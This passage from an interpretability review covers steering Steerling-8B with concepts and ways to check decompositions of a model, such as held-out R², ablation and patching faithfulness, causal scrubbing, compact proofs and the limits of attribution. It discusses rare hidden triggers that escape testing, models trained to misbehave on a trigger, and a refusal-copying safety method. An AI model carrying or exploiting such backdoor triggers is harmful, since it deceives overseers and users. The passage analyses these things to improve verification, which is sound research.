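In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered Steerling-8B towards each of 100 concepts, using 20 prompts per concept. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for text quality. The concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Steering clearly had an effect, but the concept score stayed below 1, the rating for a concept that is only weakly present.

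Madsen and colleagues found that a version of the model from late in pretraining didn't respond reliably to steering. About a third of less frequent concepts never activated at any steering strength they tried. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt worked better, with a combined score for concept and quality of 1.156, against 1.020 for steering. They then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the steering score to 1.148, about level with the earlier score for prompting.

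These tests don't directly check the formula for the final sum. Steering adds a concept's vector to the model's internal state at several layers, which changes the later layers' computations in ways the formula doesn't cover. Even changes at the last step can have side effects: subtracting a concept for publishing made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept had been making them less likely. The researchers now subtract a concept's effect only from words that it promotes.

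Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that harmful responses fell from 80% to 29% in a safety test, without further training. The method suppressed some concepts and copied in the activation pattern of the response "I cannot help with that". This could be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence for the explanations, because copying the pattern of a refusal should produce a refusal whether or not the labels are right. Guide Labs says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

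Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. In June 2026 it launched Clarity, a platform that runs on the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B, and its *Introducing Clarity* promotes the platform to potential partners. Outsiders can download the base model and test its concepts, but the claims about cost and scale are harder to check because the release doesn't include the training code.

### From 8 billion parameters to the frontier

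Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Steerling-8B has about one fiftieth as many parameters and took 7.6 × 10²² operations, or one five-hundredth as many. Leading companies now rarely publish these figures, but their current models probably took more computation to train than Llama 3.1.

For the recipe to work at that scale, any loss of performance from using the concepts would have to stay small far beyond the range of the experiments. This is uncertain because small tests failed to predict two problems in Steerling-8B's own training. A schedule that masked more and more of the text had looked slightly better in those tests, but in the full run, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak once the masking became heavy. The supervised and discovered concepts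 also became entangled late in the run. Further training largely repaired the loss of knowledge and reduced the entanglement.

The list of concepts would probably have to grow too. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the concept parts would take up less than 1% of a frontier model, but this assumes the current list, and they hope eventually to use millions of concepts. Each supervised concept needs two vectors as long as the model's internal vector, one to detect it and one to represent it. In a model the size of Llama 3.1, whose internal vectors have 16,384 numbers, a million supervised concepts would add about 33 billion parameters, or 8%. That increase may be manageable, but someone would also have to define the concepts, label many trillions of tokens and check the labels.

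The concepts would also have to keep their meanings through the rest of training. Guide Labs stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Reinforcement learning could increase leakage if a concept's activation can help earn a reward by carrying information its label doesn't mention.

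## How can a decomposition be checked against the model's behaviour?

Most of the decompositions described so far come with a score for how well they match their model, such as a reconstruction R² for small tabular networks or the share of next tokens that a transcoder gets right. A high score can come from a weak test. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. The weakest test compares the decomposition with the model on new inputs of the usual kind. A harder test uses inputs of a different kind, and a still harder one is to predict what happens when someone changes parts of the model. The strongest test is a mathematical proof that limits how large the errors can be.

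### New inputs of the same kind

Reconstruction R² is a fair test if computed on inputs that were not used to fit the decomposition. This guards against overfitting and takes little computation, but it can still miss rare events.

Suppose that a model's output has a variance of 1, except that on one input in 10,000 some trigger raises it by 5. A decomposition misses the trigger and gets everything else exactly right. Its mean squared error is 25/10,000 = 0.0025, and the total variance is about 1.0025, so

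R² = 1 − 0.0025/1.0025 ≈ 0.9975

None of the six small networks that Ferrere and colleagues decomposed had an R² this high. An R² of 0.90 leaves enough unexplained variance for about 40 triggers of this kind.

Even the R² of 0.9975 depends on the trigger appearing in the test. The chance that n random inputs all lack the trigger is 0.9999ⁿ, which is 90% for 1,000 inputs and 37% for 10,000. A tester who used 1,000 inputs would therefore usually measure an R² of exactly 1, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. In general, if n random inputs show no disagreement, we can be 95% confident only that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n.

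This matters because harmful behaviour may be rare. If the output is the log-odds of a harmful reply, adding 5 multiplies the odds by 148, which raises a probability of 0.1% to 13%. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would receive the trigger about 10,000 times a day. An attacker who knows the trigger can also use it every time, however rare it is in ordinary text. Testers can report the largest errors as well as the average, and can deliberately search for inputs where the decomposition and the model disagree, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none.

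### Inputs of a different kind

A decomposition can also fail badly when the mix of inputs changes. Take the neuron that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If each input is 1 in 90% of cases, the best sum of main effects is

0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.81

and its R² is 0.95. Now use the same formula where each input is 1 in only 10% of cases. Both inputs are usually 0, so the neuron outputs 0 while the formula gives −0.81. The R² falls to −53, which means that the squared error is 54 times as large as if we had always guessed the average.

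Testers can check a language model by editing its prompts, as Butler's team did when they replaced words in the trolley problem with synonyms. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made this into a general test. It used a system of AI agents that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes. Other agents then had to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools may still have described the activations correctly, or the agents may have used them badly.

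Prompt edits test only the changes that someone thought to try. Matching outputs also don't show that the decomposition and the model work the same way. A table of sums and a program that adds will agree on every sum in the table, although one looks answers up and the other calculates them. If we test only sums that are in the table, we have to interfere with the computation to tell the two apart.

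### Changing parts of the model

Researchers often claim that a circuit, a small set of a model's components and connections, accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. They test this by removing everything else and measuring how well the model still performs. Removing a part, called ablation, means replacing its activation with another value. The simplest choice is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of prompts. Activation patching, also called resample ablation, uses the activation from a different prompt.

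The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 and completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The replacement activations come from similar sentences with three different names. The usual score is

faithfulness = (lead of "Mary" over "John" in the circuit) / (the same lead in the full model)

where each lead is a difference in logits. A score of 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name as strongly as the full model does. The circuit's discoverers reported 87% in 2023.

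Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score depends heavily on details of the procedure:

- Removing individual connections instead of whole components raised the score. In the version closest to the original claim, the median was well over 100%.
- Patching gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Removing parts at every token position, instead of only at positions outside the circuit, lowered the score.
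- Computing the mean activation from more prompts raised it.

The result even depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 89%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

Scores also varied greatly between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while being far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others. Miller's team recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

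They argue that the method of removal partly defines the task, not that ablation is useless. Mean ablation preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation removes that information too. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of earlier characters that are "x". The model uses one of its connections only for information about token positions. Since that information is the same for every prompt, patching changes nothing and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, because patching tests only the information that differs between prompts, while zeroing tests all the information the connection carries.

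A benchmark can at least make scores comparable by fixing these choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this in *MIB* for four tasks and models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of their metrics is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. They also tested how well different methods locate a known concept inside a model, and found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

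*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results on this benchmark. On the task of choosing between names in GPT-2, random circuits had a gap of 0.75. A standard search method had a gap of 0.03 when it used patching, as the benchmark's own test does, but 0.29 when it used mean ablation. This fits Miller's explanation. Success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another. One competition entry had a gap of 0.01 on the names task in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.45 on simple multiple-choice questions in the same model.

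Ordinary changes to the prompts can matter just as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested a GPT-2 circuit containing 5% of the model's connections on several versions of the names task. The circuit was derived from sentences with two people, but its faithfulness was only 0.07 on such sentences and fell to −0.62 when there was a third person.

A circuit can also be faithful without the full model depending on it, because faithfulness measures only what the circuit can do alone. Suppose two attention heads each supply the name "Mary" and either one is enough. A circuit with only the first head passes the test, yet removing that head from the full model changes nothing because the second still supplies the name. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds the opposite test, which removes the circuit and leaves everything else in place. Comparing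 a circuit with random ones is also useful, but this test is easy to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed every one of 100 random circuits of the same size.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is a more demanding method that can test claims about main effects and interactions inside a model. A hypothesis about a model implies that some activations can be swapped between prompts without affecting its behaviour. The tester makes all those swaps at random and checks whether performance holds up. For example, if a neuron carries only the main effect of the first word, we should be able to replace its activation with one from any other prompt that has the same first word. If the neuron instead responds to the first two words jointly, the swap will often give it the wrong value, and the model will do worse.

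Causal scrubbing has weaknesses too. The hypothesis that every part depends on everything allows no swaps, so it passes perfectly but explains nothing. The full method also treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. This makes it impractical for many models, as Miller and colleagues note. The standard is hard to meet even for models designed to be simple. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. It also reports that good scores were easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying.

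### A proved limit on the error

A proof that a decomposition and a model never differ by more than 0.5 on any input would rule out a trigger that adds 5 to the model's output but is missing from the decomposition, however rare that trigger might be. Comparing them on every input would prove this, but a language model has far too many possible prompts. Compact proofs use an explanation of the model to reduce the work. They usually guarantee a minimum accuracy for the model instead of a maximum error for the explanation, but an explanation that leaves out something important will give a weak guarantee.

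In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 parameters. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copied what it attended to. Gross and colleagues turned this description of the mechanism into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy is a calculation on the weights that gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and they measured the length of a proof by its number of arithmetic operations.

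| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst of each group | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first. To show that the model is right about 5, 9, 40, 12, we only need to check the sequences that keep the 40 and the final 12 and fill the other places with copies of numbers from the original. Attention takes weighted averages, so if the model is right in all these simpler cases, it is also right about the original sequence, which is a mixture of them.

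The third proof guarantees less because it leaves out more detail, and the prover has to assume the worst about whatever is left out. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation. Mean ablation replaces an unexplained part with its average, while a proof replaces it with its worst-case value.

One way to reduce this loss is to separate main effects from interactions. Suppose that a proof needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where every input is between 0 and 1 and

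f = 5y + 0.1x

g = −5y + 0.1z

The lowest value of the sum is 0. Finding the minimum of each function separately gives 0 for f and −5 for g, which guarantees that the sum is at least −5. This bound is too low because it uses y = 0 in f and y = 1 in g. If we first average g over z and move the result, −5y + 0.05, into f, the terms in y cancel and the two minima add up to 0. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee in the table fell to 34.9%.

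Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. A compact proof can therefore measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favours the method because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple.

The main obstacle to proving such guarantees for larger models is that small errors add up. Unless we know how errors in different parts of the model combine, we have to assume the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the proved limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The limit can also grow quickly with depth. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the limit after ten layers is about 10, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

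*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended the method to MLP layers, aiming to bound a layer's behaviour without running it on every input. With 100,000 parameters and 10,000 inputs, checking every input takes about a billion operations, while the ideal proof would take about 110,000.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) is closer to an additive model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from a single set of features. The proof approximates an MLP layer by a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, so interactions between features become an error term. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the resulting limits were informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. The researchers also trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at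 each neuron in a middle layer, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. They also report early evidence of significant interactions in models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, which may help find such triggers.

Even a valid proof may not rule out rare failures. A proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% still allows mistakes on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 requires a guaranteed accuracy above 99.99%. A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for avoiding harmful advice.

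### Limits of attribution scores

Many explanations of large models give each input one score, as Shapley values do. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Complete" means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and "linear" means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

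Two models with a single input, x, show the problem. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. With x = 0 as the baseline, any complete method gives the input a score of 1 at x = 1 in both models. But a small further increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's (if both lines continue past 1), so someone who had only the score would have to guess whether to increase x. A plot of the whole curve would show the difference, so the result is a bigger problem for Shapley values computed from functional ANOVA terms than for the full terms themselves.

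The theorem shows that attribution scores alone can't rule out the models on which they mislead, though it doesn't imply that attribution fails on every model. Bilodeau's team recommend choosing a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For instance, to learn whether a higher x raises the output, we can increase x slightly and check whether the output rises.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model might be. By this measure, the slopes at a single point are not informative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP values are not informative about decision trees. Both become informative if we already know the function is simple enough, such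 as a shallow tree or a function with small slopes and curvature. The researchers doubt that current local explanations can satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

According to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), scores for individual inputs fail even for very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated, while scores for groups of inputs can succeed. The product x₁·x₂ shows why groups help. When both inputs are 1, setting either or both to 0 lowers the output by 1. Two individual scores would each have to equal 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible, but adding a pairwise term solves the problem.

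Some practitioners think that critics of attribution methods expect too much. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many of the criticisms as guidance for research, but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have defined exactly what it measures. The objection is reasonable when an analyst uses an attribution score to decide what to examine next and can check the result, but much less convincing when the score itself is the evidence that a model is safe.

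As another solution, Günther's team suggest guaranteeing that an explanation holds for a whole region around an input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to do this for attention. They calculate limits on a transformer's internal vectors when its input varies within a fixed range. From these, they can certify, for example, that the same positions keep receiving the most attention throughout that range. The certificate is much stronger than an observation on one prompt, but it covers only small changes to that prompt.
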